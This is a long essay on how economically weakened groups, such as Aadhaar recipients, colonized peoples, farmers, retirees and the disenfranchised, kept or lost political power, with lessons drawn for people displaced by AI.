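Brazil had eliminated paper ballots from state elections by 2002, and the share of valid votes still rose. A government can abolish an old procedure without shutting people out if nearly everyone finds the new one easier. An alternative matters most when some people cannot use the new system even when they try, and that alternative has to work without whatever they lack. Paper fingerprints in Andhra Pradesh met that condition, but text messages in Jharkhand often did not. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend offline fallbacks first, followed by improving recipients' experience instead of prioritizing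 savings.

Such problems may persist partly because the government spends less when a welfare system wrongly turns someone away, so it has little financial reason to find the fault. Some governments tolerate complicated claims procedures for a similar reason. By contrast, a fault in a tax website costs the government money, and officials are likely to hear about it the same day.

AI could make public services easier to use, much as the voting machine did. An assistant that answers spoken questions in a local language would help people who can't read a form, and the World Bank describes low-cost tools that work through voice calls and basic phones. But if the assistant misunderstands a regional accent and there is no clerk to ask, the caller is in the same position as someone whose fingerprint won't scan.

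Officials also need a way to find out who is being excluded. Brazil's election results included a count of invalid votes, so the problem with paper ballots was visible in every election. A shop's sales records don't show whether a missing customer didn't need grain or went home after a failed scan. According to Ideas for India, the authority that runs Aadhaar denied researchers' reports of exclusion in Jharkhand but published no figures of its own. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend continuously asking recipients about their experience and adding questions about Aadhaar to national household surveys, which also reach people who have stopped coming to the shop.

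## What do colonial-era technology gaps show?

Households in Jharkhand and voters in Brazil were dealing with their own governments and could at least vote against them, an option colonized peoples rarely had. By one estimate, Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent in 1914. Better technology made much of this expansion possible, but the expansion also depended on disease, tax collectors and local allies.

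### Steamboats, quinine and rifles

Headrick's *Imperialism and Technology* (2010), the introduction to a history of technology and empire, describes how nineteenth-century advances removed different obstacles to conquest. Steam gunboats could travel up rivers and into shallow seas where sailing ships could not go. Medical advances, above all the use of quinine against malaria, opened the interior of Africa. Faster-firing guns then made conquest cheap and quick. Headrick considers technology necessary to explain these conquests, but not sufficient.

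Malaria gave some Africans leverage. Saylor Academy's *Facilitating Imperialism through Advanced Technologies* explains that the disease killed so many Europeans that they had to trade through the African merchants who controlled business on the coast. Once Europeans could take quinine, they could bypass these merchants, who lost their leverage even though they were as good at their work as before.

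In the Americas, the Spanish brought diseases that were new to the people living there, which helped them conquer the region. They also relied on allies, capturing the Aztec capital with about 900 Spaniards and some 75,000 soldiers from peoples who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. In India, Headrick attributes Britain's success to tactics and organization more than to weapons. The East India Company recruited most of its soldiers locally and from 1765 collected Bengal's taxes, so Indians supplied much of the manpower and money for the conquest.

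Europe's lead was fairly recent. According to a review of Headrick's book in the history journal Connections, Western technology in the fifteenth century was little different from that of rival civilizations, and in some respects inferior. The lead also had limits. After the Second World War, insurgents defeated powers that controlled the air.

### Why Europe led in gunpowder weapons

Gunpowder technology came from China, and the Japanese, Indians and Ottomans used it expertly, but Europeans dominated it by the 1700s. The economic historian Philip Hoffman thinks this mattered because "it allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence" (*The Power of Gunpowder*, Caltech Magazine, 2016).

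Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, explains Europe's lead with a model of two rulers who decide whether to fight over a prize, such as territory or glory. Each pays a fixed cost to set up an army and a tax system, then chooses how much to spend. His chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. Raising money also has a political cost, because subjects and nobles resist. Both rulers go to war if

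prize ≥ fixed cost × (1 + r)²

Here, r is the higher of the two rulers' political costs of raising a unit of money, divided by the lower. If they fight, their total spending equals the prize divided by the sum of the two costs. Armies learn by fighting, so more spending on a weapon tends to improve it faster.

As an invented example, suppose the prize is 100, the fixed cost is 10 and each ruler's political cost is 1. The right-hand side is 40, so they fight and spend 50 in total. If one ruler conquers all his neighbors, his successor's only possible enemies are far away, and the fixed cost of fighting them might be 30. The right-hand side rises to 120, so nobody fights and weapons stop improving. If the enemies are close but both rulers face a political cost of 5, they still fight but spend only 10 in total, so they learn much less.

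Western Europe had many rival states close together, and their kings won glory from war while their subjects bore most of the burden. The major powers spent 40 to 80 percent of their budgets on the military. Japan, by contrast, had no nearby enemies left once the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country after 1603. China was at war 56 percent of the time between 1500 and 1799, slightly more than France, but the figure drops to 3 percent without the wars involving nomads on horseback, against whom guns long remained ineffective.

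Nobody can observe the political costs directly, so Hoffman infers them from tax revenue and resistance to taxes, which leaves some room to fit the model to the outcome. The Japanese case is convincing, though, and it shows that a country can choose well for its own people and still become vulnerable to others that chose differently. Peace made the Japanese better off, but it also left them with outdated weapons when American warships arrived in 1853.

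### Were people safer if colonizers needed their labor?

If institutions treat people better when they need those people's labor, colonizers who wanted labor should have treated local people better than colonizers who wanted land did. The historian Patrick Wolfe drew this contrast in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), arguing that settlers who want land have a reason to eliminate the society already living on it, by killing, expelling or absorbing its members.

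Wolfe compared how American rules classified Black people and Native Americans. Enslaved people's children added to their owners' wealth, and the rules classed people with even slight African ancestry as Black. Native Americans' children added to the number of people with a claim to land, and the rules tended to treat those with mixed ancestry as less Native. Both sets of rules served the interests of white landowners. The contrast is less clear elsewhere, because colonizers also put many Indigenous people to work, for example on Australian cattle stations and in Spanish missions in California. Slaveholders also needed the people they enslaved but gave them no influence.

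The Dutch colonial government badly wanted the labor of Javanese villagers, and from the early 1830s it forced them to grow sugar, coffee and other crops for export under what it called the Cultivation System. *The Demographic Effects of Colonialism* (de Zwart, Gallardo-Albarrán and Rijpma, 2022) reports that Johannes van den Bosch, the governor-general who designed the system, argued that peasants would not take jobs at competitive wages because they had plenty of productive land. The peasants were therefore in a strong bargaining position, and the government responded by forcing them to work instead of offering better pay.

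In the pension example's terms, L was large, because the Dutch had a lot to lose if the Javanese refused to work. At its peak, the system supplied more than a third of Dutch government revenue by one estimate and more than half by another. But a large L also gives a ruler more reason to reduce p, the chance that a refusal succeeds. Villagers had no vote in the Netherlands and had recently lost a series of wars against the Dutch, so it was easier for the Dutch to use force than to make concessions.

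De Zwart and colleagues compared death rates with demands for forced labor across Java's provinces from 1834 to 1879. An epidemic could affect both, so they also used world prices of coffee and sugar, which changed how much labor the Dutch wanted for reasons unrelated to health in Java. Death rates rose with forced labor, probably because of malnutrition and infections that spread on unhygienic plantations. In 1840, there were 30 additional deaths for every 1,000 workers the government called up, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Forced labour in nineteenth century Java cost many lives* (2021). De Zwart and colleagues estimate that overall mortality would have been roughly 10 to 30 percent higher by the late 1870s if the system had not been abolished.

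The village heads did much better. The Dutch had too few officials to manage more than 10,000 sugar villages, so they relied on these men to assign land and labor (Dell and Olken, 2018, *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy*). Village heads had traditionally served limited terms with the consent of landholders. The Dutch gave them payments that rose with the sugar crop, installed friendly candidates and, after 1854, made the position hereditary. In Kedu province, village heads took over more than half of the land. Dutch dependence on Java gave leverage mostly to the people who controlled the workers.

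Political pressure in the Netherlands probably did more for the workers. After the Dutch parliament gained partial control over colonial affairs in 1848, complaints of abuse led to a major investigation and a public controversy. The government stopped requiring most of the minor crops in the 1860s. Coffee, consistently the most profitable crop, was the last to be dropped, and compulsory deliveries ended in 1917.

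Parts of Java did benefit later. Dell and Olken compared places near the 94 sugar factories with places near similarly suitable sites along the same rivers. To check that the differences weren't due to chance, they generated 1,000 alternative arrangements of the factories. People living within a few kilometers of an old factory now consume about 10 percent more than people over 10 kilometers away. They are also better educated and more likely to work in manufacturing or retail.

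Dell and Olken think these areas gained because sugar factories attracted other food businesses and the Dutch built roads and railways to the ports. Colonizers in Peru and the Congo, who extracted silver and rubber, left much less behind for the people they forced to work. The study compares places within Java, so it doesn't show whether Java as a whole gained from Dutch rule. Dell and Olken also say the system probably did great harm to those it coerced, and most of the people who later benefited were born after it ended.

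### Guns for captives

In much of West Africa, Europeans stayed on the coast until the nineteenth century and bought captives from African rulers and merchants, who often wanted guns in return. *The British gunpowder industry and Atlantic slavery, c.1701-1807* (Radburn, 2021) reports that Europeans exported millions of firearms to Atlantic Africa during the eighteenth century. Some historians think the guns increased enslavement, because raiders used them to seize people, whom they then sold for more guns. Others emphasize that slavery and slave trading already existed in Africa and that many captives came from wars with political aims. A king of Asante, in what is now Ghana, insisted that he did not make war "to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief".

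*The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade* (Whatley, 2017) tested these views with annual records of British trade from 1699 to 1807. When gunpowder shipments were unusually high, slave exports rose the following year. The delay suggests people were using the gunpowder to capture others, since a direct exchange of gunpowder for captives would show up in the same year. Whatley repeated the test with 17 harmless goods, and the result held only for gunpowder. Higher slave exports then attracted more gunpowder for another two or three years.

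Whatley estimates that a 1 percent increase in gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50 percent over five years. This can't be literally true, because by one estimate gun shipments alone grew tenfold between the 1680s and the 1780s. His evidence is much better for the cycle's existence than for its size.

A ruler who disliked this trade would have found it hard to leave. A kingdom without guns was at risk from neighbors that had them, and rulers who had guns needed to keep buying gunpowder. Supplies also depended on decisions in London, where the government restricted private gunpowder exports during the Seven Years' War until slave traders obtained exemptions. Some of the rulers who bought guns still became more powerful, and the people they sold suffered the harm of their dependence on European suppliers.

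### The decline of Indian textiles

India lost much of its textile industry through trade, although it was under colonial rule for most of that time. It had sold cotton cloth around the world for centuries, and *The Indian challenge and the rise of Manchester* presents the growth of Manchester's cotton industry as a competitive response to that success. By a widely used estimate, India's share of world manufacturing output fell from about a quarter in 1750 to 2 percent in 1900.

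The economists David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson argued in 2008 that the causes of India's textile decline changed around 1810. Before then, the breakup of the Mughal Empire and a series of droughts reduced harvests. Food prices rose, textile workers needed higher wages, and Indian cloth became less competitive abroad. After that, British factories became so productive that they could undersell Indian producers even in India.

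Other historians put more weight on colonial policy. Britain restricted imports of Indian cloth for much of the eighteenth century, but British cloth later entered India almost freely. The East India Company also forced weavers in Bengal to sell to it below the market price. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy has pointed out that hand spinning collapsed but many handloom weavers stayed in business, some by using cheap imported yarn.

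These explanations are compatible. British factories would have threatened Indian spinners under any government, but an independent India could have taxed imported cloth while its own entrepreneurs built mills, as the United States did. India did eventually build mills, with uneven success. Nagar (2025) compared the British and Indian textile industries between 1860 and 1940. British wages were far higher and British capital only slightly cheaper, so India should have had lower costs in both cotton and jute. But low wages were not enough to win back the cotton industry, and India beat Britain decisively only in jute.

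### Four societies that kept some independence

Ethiopia fought two European armies in the late nineteenth century, with opposite results. In 1868, a British force marched inland against Emperor Tewodros II, who was holding Europeans hostage. Tewodros had made European craftsmen build him cannon, but regional rulers who opposed him helped the British, and he lost. By 1896, Menelik II had most of the regional lords on his side. He had also spent years buying rifles, including from Italy, which hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate. He paid for weapons partly with ivory, gold and slaves from peoples he had conquered to the south. At Adwa, about 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, defeated an Italian-led army of fewer than 20,000.

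Japan rebuilt its state as well as its army. After 1868, the new Meiji government introduced conscription and a national land tax. It hired foreign experts and replaced them with Japanese ones when it could. Japan had to accept treaties that exempted foreigners from its courts until 1899 and limited its tariffs until 1911. By then it had colonies of its own, including Taiwan, where it built a sugar industry that Dell and Olken liken to the Dutch one in Java.

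Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Its kings opened the country to trade, centralized the administration and hired advisers from several countries, so that no single empire supplied them all. In 1893, French gunboats sailed up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claim to most of Laos. Three years later, Britain and France agreed to leave the center of the country alone. Siam later ceded more territory to both.

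In Bechuanaland, now Botswana, the Tswana were already under British protection when Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company sought to take over their land. Three chiefs, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, traveled to London in 1895 to object. The colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, first told them to reach an agreement with the company. They then toured British towns and won the support of churches and temperance societies. Chamberlain let them stay under the Crown in return for a strip of land for a railway and a new tax. The chiefs won through public opinion and had no treaty right that a court would uphold. Their country remained under British rule until 1966.

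Cases of states that survived can mislead because the states that fell often tried the same things. If ten states bought rifles and nine fell anyway, a history of the tenth alone would make it seem that rifles had saved it.

| Method | Kept some independence | Tried something similar and lost |
|---|---|---|
| Buying modern weapons | Ethiopia at Adwa, 1896 | The Ndebele kingdom, which the company conquered in 1893 |
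| Copying technology and reforming the state | Japan after 1868 | Egypt, which Britain occupied in 1882 |
| Playing rival empires off against each other | Siam in the 1890s | Burma, which Britain annexed in 1886 |
| Appealing to a higher authority | The Tswana chiefs, 1895 | Ndebele envoys, who met Queen Victoria in 1889 |

The Ndebele, in what is now Zimbabwe, traded mining rights to Rhodes's agents for rifles, but his company brought machine guns. Burma's approaches to France gave Britain a reason to invade, while Siam survived partly because both empires wanted a buffer between them. The Tswana were also lucky. Within weeks of their agreement with Chamberlain, the company's men launched a failed raid on the Transvaal from Bechuanaland, and the scandal ended the company's hopes of taking over the rest of Bechuanaland.

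Survival could also be temporary. Italy returned to Ethiopia in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and occupied the country until 1941. Ethiopia was a member of the League of Nations, which failed to stop the invasion.

Comparing Ethiopia in 1868 with Ethiopia in 1896 avoids part of the problem, because the defeat and the victory happened in the same country. It suggests that unity and weapons together could succeed where cannon alone had failed, though Italy was also a weaker opponent than Britain. Unity didn't necessarily give ordinary people more say. Japanese farmers paid for much of their country's independence through the land tax, but they could not vote for a national parliament until 1890, when only about 1 percent of the population could vote.

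### Conquest, officials and self-sufficiency

Gradual disempowerment would not require an invasion. The Dutch used force in Java because no machine could plant and cut cane for them. A company with capable robots would have no reason to conscript anyone, so AI could end this kind of exploitation. The company would still want energy, minerals and sites for data centers from other countries. In that respect it would resemble Wolfe's settlers more than the Dutch, although data centers need far less land than farms did.

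Colonial rule also depended on people at every level. The Dutch needed village heads, the East India Company needed Indian soldiers, and Chamberlain had to consider churchgoing British voters. Some of these people could refuse an order or feel ashamed of a policy. If AI did the work of administrators and soldiers, fewer people could refuse.

Many colonized societies could still feed themselves, whereas most countries today rely on foreign suppliers for essential goods and services. A Javanese village that lost its trade with the Dutch would still have had rice. A country that ran its hospitals, banks and tax office on foreign AI might have no substitute if it lost access. Menelik's Italian rifles kept working after Italy became his enemy, but an AI service that runs in another country's data centers could stop the day that country became hostile.

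## Can votes and organization keep a group's power when its economic weight falls?

Javanese villagers had no vote in the Netherlands, so they had little to fall back on when the Dutch forced them to grow sugar. Farmers in rich democracies have much more. Their share of jobs and output has fallen for generations, yet their governments gave them more and more help for much of that time. Retired people, most of whom do no paid work, became one of the strongest groups in American politics. If these groups kept or gained power while the economy depended on them less, others might do the same.

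### Why farm support grew as farming shrank

Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen (2013), in *Political Economy of Public Policies*, reviewed research on farm policy alongside World Bank data on 82 countries from 1955 to 2010. One of their measures compares the help farmers get with the help that other producers of tradable goods get:

relative assistance = 100 × [(100 + a) / (100 + b) − 1]

Here, a is the percentage by which government policy raises farmers' receipts above their free-market level, and b is the corresponding percentage for other industries. Suppose import taxes raise farmers' receipts by 40 percent and manufacturers' by 12 percent. Relative assistance is then 100 × (140/112 − 1), or 25 percent. A negative figure means policy favors industry over farming.

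| Relative assistance to farmers (%) | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | −13 | 42 | 126 | 180 | 148 |
| Taiwan | −4 | 3 | 20 | 47 | 63 |
| India | −51 | −41 | −11 | −13 | 0 |
| China | no data | no data | −54 | −17 | 2 |

Governments have tended to tax farmers while their countries were poor and subsidize them once the countries became rich. South Korea switched from taxing farmers to subsidizing them within about a decade. In the European Union, farm policy still took 40 percent of the common budget when Anderson and colleagues were writing.

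Arithmetic explains part of this. Imagine a country of 1,000 people where every farmer receives $1,000 a year at the expense of everyone else. If there are 500 farmers, each of the others pays $1,000. If there are only 20, each of the others pays about $20. The farmers have lost 480 votes, but each remaining farmer has as much at stake as before, and the people paying have little reason to learn about the policy. Anderson and colleagues cite models in which, under plausible assumptions, this weaker opposition outweighs the lost votes. Rich families also spend a smaller share of their budget on food, so higher prices anger them less. In the pension example's terms, c, the political damage from granting the demand, falls faster than v, the penalty for refusing it.

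Small groups may also be easier to organize. In a large group, people are tempted to leave the lobbying to others because they benefit either way. Better roads and telephones helped farmers work together, and food processors and farm cooperatives often lobbied alongside them. But researchers disagree about how much this explains, since even rich countries have many farmers, and their interests can conflict. In late nineteenth-century Europe, large grain growers wanted tariffs that many small livestock farmers opposed.

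Decline can make lobbying more worthwhile, because few new firms enter a shrinking industry and the existing ones keep more of what they win. In a growing industry, a subsidy attracts new competitors, who soon reduce the profits.

Votes clearly helped farmers, but a voting majority did not guarantee them favorable policies. When governments extended the vote to small farmers and tenants in the early twentieth century, farm protection increased, and more recent transitions to democracy have also tended to help farmers. But Communist governments also moved from taxing farmers to supporting them, without competitive elections. Stalin taxed farmers heavily, while Brezhnev, who governed a richer Soviet Union, subsidized them. In the 1960s, India was a democracy and most of its workers were farmers, yet its policies cut farmers' receipts by about half relative to other producers'. City dwellers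 were fewer but found it easier to organize.

Farm support could also shrink again. In the European Union, relative assistance fell from an average of 77 percent in the 1980s to 11 percent between 2005 and 2010. High world food prices account for some of the fall, and the usual version of the measure leaves out direct payments that don't depend on what a farmer grows. But Anderson and colleagues think the switch to direct payments also helped reduce support. Import barriers had hidden much of the cost in food prices, whereas the payments appeared in the budget, where taxpayers could see them and object.

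### Extra seats for the countryside

Many American rural areas once had far more state legislators than their populations justified. Florida kept using district lines from the 1920s because its legislature repeatedly failed to agree on new ones. The US Supreme Court began to intervene with *Baker v. Carr* in 1962, and within about a decade every state had redrawn its districts to have nearly equal populations.

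Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder (2000), in *Equal Votes, Equal Money*, used this change to find out how much the extra seats had been worth. They measured each county's representation by dividing its seats per person by the state average. A county with three legislators per 100,000 people, in a state that averages two, scores 1.5. They then compared the money states sent to local governments in about 3,100 counties before and after the rulings.

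In 47 of the 48 states that Ansolabehere and colleagues studied, counties generally gained or lost state money as they gained or lost seats. They say that, allowing for changes in poverty, income and turnout, doubling a county's representation raised its state money per person by almost 20 percent. Their estimate that 1 percent more representation brought 0.17 percent more money implies a slightly smaller increase, of about 12 percent. In the version published in 2002, they calculate that equal districts moved about $7 billion a year to counties that had previously had too few seats.

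Earlier researchers had missed this because they looked mainly at total spending, which equal districts barely affected. Democratic cities and Republican suburbs had both been underrepresented, so the rulings did little to change the balance between the parties.

This money paid for services such as schools, roads and welfare. Most American farm subsidies come from the federal government, so the study can't show how much farm protection resulted from extra rural seats. It does show that the seats themselves brought counties more money, and that this advantage didn't last long after the extra seats were gone. By around 1980, counties outside the South that had once had extra seats no longer received noticeably more. The US Senate still gives every state two seats regardless of population, but Ansolabehere and colleagues report that studies disagree about how much this affects federal spending.

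Equal districts didn't guarantee equal treatment either. *The Last Shall Be Last* examined spending by legislative district in six states and found that unequal seats gave rural areas the same advantage. It also found that districts with more immigrants received significantly less money, even after allowing for many other differences.

### How retirees became powerful

The political scientist Andrea Campbell writes in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* that older Americans were once the least politically active age group. Social Security, which Congress created in 1935, at first paid small pensions to a minority of retirees. By the 1970s it covered nearly all older people and kept most of them out of poverty. By the early 1980s they were voting, donating to campaigns and contacting officials more than younger people did.

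Campbell argues that the program itself caused much of this change. It gave older people free time, a steady income, and a strong reason to care what the government did. It also turned them into a group. Reaching 65 had meant little when most people had to keep working, but once it brought a pension, parties and organizations such as AARP could appeal to older people as a bloc. When the Reagan administration tried to cut benefits for early retirees in 1981, so many older people wrote to Congress that the proposal soon failed.

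Later generations of retirees were also healthier and had spent longer in school, so the timing doesn't prove that Social Security was responsible. Comparing richer and poorer retirees gives better evidence. Rich people are usually more politically active than poor people, but poorer retirees depend much more on Social Security. *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell, 2002) reports that the poorest two-fifths of older Americans got over 80 percent of their income from the program in 1992, while the richest fifth got 18 percent. It also finds that poorer retirees were more likely than richer ones to write to officials about the program. The pattern was weaker for voting and donating, presumably because people do both for many reasons.

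Retirement also leaves people with more time for politics. In a 1990 survey, older Americans reported over 12 hours of free time a day, while people aged 35 to 49 reported five. Many older Americans had little money or schooling, but they voted at higher rates than people of working age. People can therefore have considerable political influence without doing paid work.

Depending on the government doesn't make everyone politically active, though. People on means-tested welfare also have a lot to lose from cuts, but they are much less likely to speak up. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Receiving Aid, Receiving Respect* describes research by the sociologist Sarah Bruch and colleagues, who link this partly to how welfare offices treat people. A retiree gets a pension as a right, while a welfare recipient may have to satisfy a caseworker every few months. If AI left many people living on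 public payments, automatic payments to everyone would probably make them a stronger political group than payments they had to keep proving they deserved.

### Do farmers and retirees still depend on people who work?

Neither group is economically useless. Farmers grow food and can block a highway with tractors. Retirees have children who might otherwise have to support them, and most workers hope to retire. These groups may be powerful only because people the economy does need have reasons to take their side.

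Older people's situation before Social Security is evidence against the simplest form of this objection. In the early twentieth century, men generally worked for as long as they could and then relied on relatives or charity, according to Harvard Magazine's *Making Things Happen* (2003). Older people were among the poorest and politically weakest Americans, even though they had working children who also expected to grow old. Those ties to workers did not make them powerful without a program and an organization.

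Those ties may still have been necessary. Workers pay for Social Security through a tax on wages, and retirees can say they paid in when it was their turn. Campbell thinks this is one reason the program carries no stigma. A person who never found a job because AI could do it more cheaply would have a harder time making that claim.

Replacing wage taxes with taxes on AI companies would also reverse the arithmetic that helped farmers. Suppose that, in the country of 1,000 people, 20 AI owners fund a $1,000 yearly benefit for each of the other 980, so each owner pays $49,000 a year. The owners then have the most at stake per person, and they are few enough to organize easily. The other 980 have nearly all the votes, and if the benefit is most of their income, they may defend it as hard as poorer retirees defended Social Security. But they would first have to organize, which India's farmers found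 difficult even though they were a majority.

Farmers and retirees kept their political influence in countries where a large workforce could pay for them. Their success is therefore better evidence about what happens when a minority loses its economic role than when most adults have no paid work.

### Whose opinions does policy follow?

Farmers and retirees had organizations and well-defined demands as well as votes. In a much-discussed 2014 paper, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American policy with public opinion to find out how much influence ordinary voters have without such advantages. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income range and among people at the 90th percentile,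 who earn more than nine-tenths of the population. They also recorded which side the main interest groups took.

When Gilens and Page considered the opinion of average citizens alone, it predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. The coefficient measures how strongly policy followed opinion. When they considered average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups together, the coefficients were 0.03, 0.76 and 0.56 respectively. They concluded that average citizens mostly got what they wanted when affluent people wanted it too. In a reply to critics, excerpted on the Election Law Blog, they repeated that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence over what their government does".

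The main difficulty is that average and affluent citizens agreed so often that it is hard to tell which group policymakers were responding to. The correlation between the two groups' opinions was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey errors.

Bashir (2015) tested how badly this could mislead them. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of affluent citizens, and applied a simplified version of their method. In over 20 percent of trials, the estimates showed average citizens having practically no influence. Their result could therefore have come from a country where average citizens have considerable influence, although Bashir also found it more likely to come from one where they don't. He adds that their model explained less than 10 percent of the variation in the proposals'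 outcomes, so most of what determines policy must be outside the model.

A simpler approach is to look only at proposals on which the two groups disagreed. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 percent of the same proposals. On the remaining 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 37 percent of the changes that only the affluent favored happened, compared with 26 percent of those that only the middle favored. They also found that poor people did slightly worse than both groups, mainly because the other groups could block policies that poor people wanted.

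In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, the political scientist Peter Enns finds that policy generally ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. This can happen even when the two groups' levels of support differ. In an invented example, 60 percent of middle-income people and 75 percent of affluent people support a new bridge, while 30 percent and 45 percent support a new stadium. The groups differ by 15 points on both projects, but a government that listened to either would build the bridge first.

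These criticisms make it hard to argue that average Americans have no influence. But the argument about coincidental representation is less reassuring if average and affluent Americans stop agreeing. Both groups mostly lived on wages in those years, so they often wanted similar things from the economy. People at the 90th percentile are typically well-paid professionals and managers rather than owners of large companies, and AI may replace some of their work too. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if most citizens and the owners of AI wanted different things.

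European studies have found a similar bias. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that policy in Germany followed the opinions of people with higher incomes more closely than those of poorer people, and Wouter Schakel found much the same in the Netherlands. Private donations play a smaller part in German and Dutch politics than in American politics, so campaign money is unlikely to fully explain the bias.

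The evidence from government budgets is more hopeful. In rich democracies, taxes and public spending have largely served the economic interests of the middle class, and its influence over them has stayed fairly steady even as pre-tax incomes have grown more unequal. The middle class seems to be represented mainly through political parties. In Brazil, voting machines made poorer people's ballots count, which shifted public spending toward health care. Votes can evidently shift budgets, but in all these cases employers still needed the voters' work.

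### Who outside the AI frontier could do the same?

Farmers and retirees could vote in the countries that decided what they received. Organizations or programs gave them a common cause, and others could afford to meet their demands. Groups outside the AI frontier share these advantages to different degrees, and the table gives a rough judgment for each group.

| Group | Can vote where politicians make the decisions | Has an organization or program in common | Others could meet its demands cheaply |
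|---|---|---|---|
| Late-adopting regions | Yes | Often, through local government and business groups | Yes, if there are few such regions |
| Office workers whom AI displaces | Yes | Sometimes, through unions or professional bodies | Not if there are many of them |
| People without usable access | On domestic policy | Rarely | Often |
| People who refuse AI | Yes | In some religious groups and professions | Often |
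| Countries without frontier developers | No | Sometimes, through regional blocs | Depends on the demand |

Late-adopting regions have the most in common with farmers, especially where the electoral system gives rural areas extra seats. These regions could probably keep politicians' attention. But the tariffs that former factory regions won show that attention doesn't always bring useful help.

Displaced office workers might do better as a small minority than as a large one. If AI replaced only translators, the rest of the workforce could fund their pensions at little cost to each worker. If it replaced most office workers, far fewer people would be left to fund the pensions, and the displaced workers would be harder to organize because there would be so many of them. They would have free time, as retirees do, but at first they would have no shared benefit program to defend.

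People who can't or won't use AI often ask for something cheap, such as a staffed counter and a paper form. Some are retired, so an organization like AARP could take up their case. But in many poorer countries, people without access are numerous and scattered across the countryside, much like the farmers whom governments used to tax.

The history of Social Security also suggests that a group can get a program before it is powerful. Congress created the pension decades before older people became the most politically active age group, and the pension helped them become strong enough to defend it. A government could likewise create a program for people displaced by AI before they are organized enough to demand one.

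## Which legal guarantees have protected weaker groups, and which have failed?

Retired Americans can use their votes to defend their benefits. Groups that could not vote, or were too few to win an election anywhere, have depended on legal guarantees, which are supposed to hold even when the majority would prefer to drop them. Some of these guarantees have lasted more than a century, while others became worthless within a few years even though their wording had not changed.

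### How people without the vote won it

People without the vote depend on those who have it to extend it to them. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of concessions helps explain why rulers sometimes choose this concession. A frightened government could lower the price of bread instead, but the crowd knows it could raise the price again once they went home. The vote is a more believable offer because it gives people some power after the danger has passed. In the pension example's terms, the group exchanges a briefly high p and large L for a lasting v.

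Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested this on Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. Before the Act, at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began smashing the threshing machines that were taking their winter work, and the unrest grew into 2,818 recorded riots across England. One election had largely finished before the riots peaked. The next, in spring 1831, was in effect a referendum on reform, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed.

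Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot raised the reformers' share of the seats there by 0.47 percentage points. The riots did not predict how these places had voted in 1830, which makes it less likely that the rioters lived in areas that already favored reform. Because the riots had spread along the roads from one village, Aidt and Franck also used travel time from that village as a check, and found a larger effect.

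Across England, the reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9 to 56.6 percent. Aidt and Franck's most cautious estimate is that the riots caused 5.2 percentage points of this rise. They call that about half, though it is closer to two-fifths. By their other methods, the riots can account for the whole rise. They think reform would have come eventually without the riots, "but not in 1832".

The Swing rioters did not get the vote from the 1832 Reform Act. The Act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 percent of the population, by admitting people with more property than the rioters had. Aidt and Franck argue that voters feared the laborers might join forces with middle-class radicals, so they gave the middle class enough to keep it loyal. The government hanged 19 of the rioters and transported hundreds to Australia, and most farm laborers did not get the vote until 1884. If people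 who lost their work to AI rioted, the concessions might similarly go to better-connected professionals.

In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied how members of Parliament voted on the bill in March 1831, when it passed by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support were important and that violence in towns had some influence, but that rural violence had none. Perhaps burning haystacks frightened people nearby more than they frightened politicians in London. But in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, which looks at Europe and Africa, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that credible threats of revolution have preceded reforms in many other places. If concessions usually need such a threat, a group has to obtain its guarantees before AI makes the group's strikes and protests easy to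 ignore.

### What votes and reserved seats brought

For most of the twentieth century, southern US states kept Black citizens from voting, mainly with literacy tests that officials applied unfairly. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the tests in seven of the eleven southern states. NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012) reports that fewer than 8 percent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote just before the Act, and that by 1967 every southern state had registered more than half of its Black adults.

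In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2012) asked whether places with more new voters received more public money. They compared counties with larger and smaller Black populations before and after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Heavily Black counties might have received more money anyway, for example because of school desegregation, so Cascio and Washington subtracted the corresponding change in southern states that had never used literacy tests.

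In the states that lost their literacy tests, counties received 5 percent more state money per person over the next 15 years for each additional 10 percentage points in their Black population share. The average county's increase was 12.4 percent. A later version of the study put it at 16.4 percent, according to Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015). Most of the money went to schools, and the share of Black teenagers enrolled in school rose in the same areas.

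The South had no Black governors and few Black state legislators at the time, so white politicians must have made most of these decisions. George Wallace, who had promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, was courting Black voters by 1971.

In these same years, landowners needed fewer and fewer Black farm workers. Machines picked about half of American cotton in 1960 and nearly all of it a decade later. The vote still brought Black Southerners more public money. They also had other leverage, such as boycotts and the votes of relatives who had moved north, but their case is still encouraging for people whose work AI may replace.

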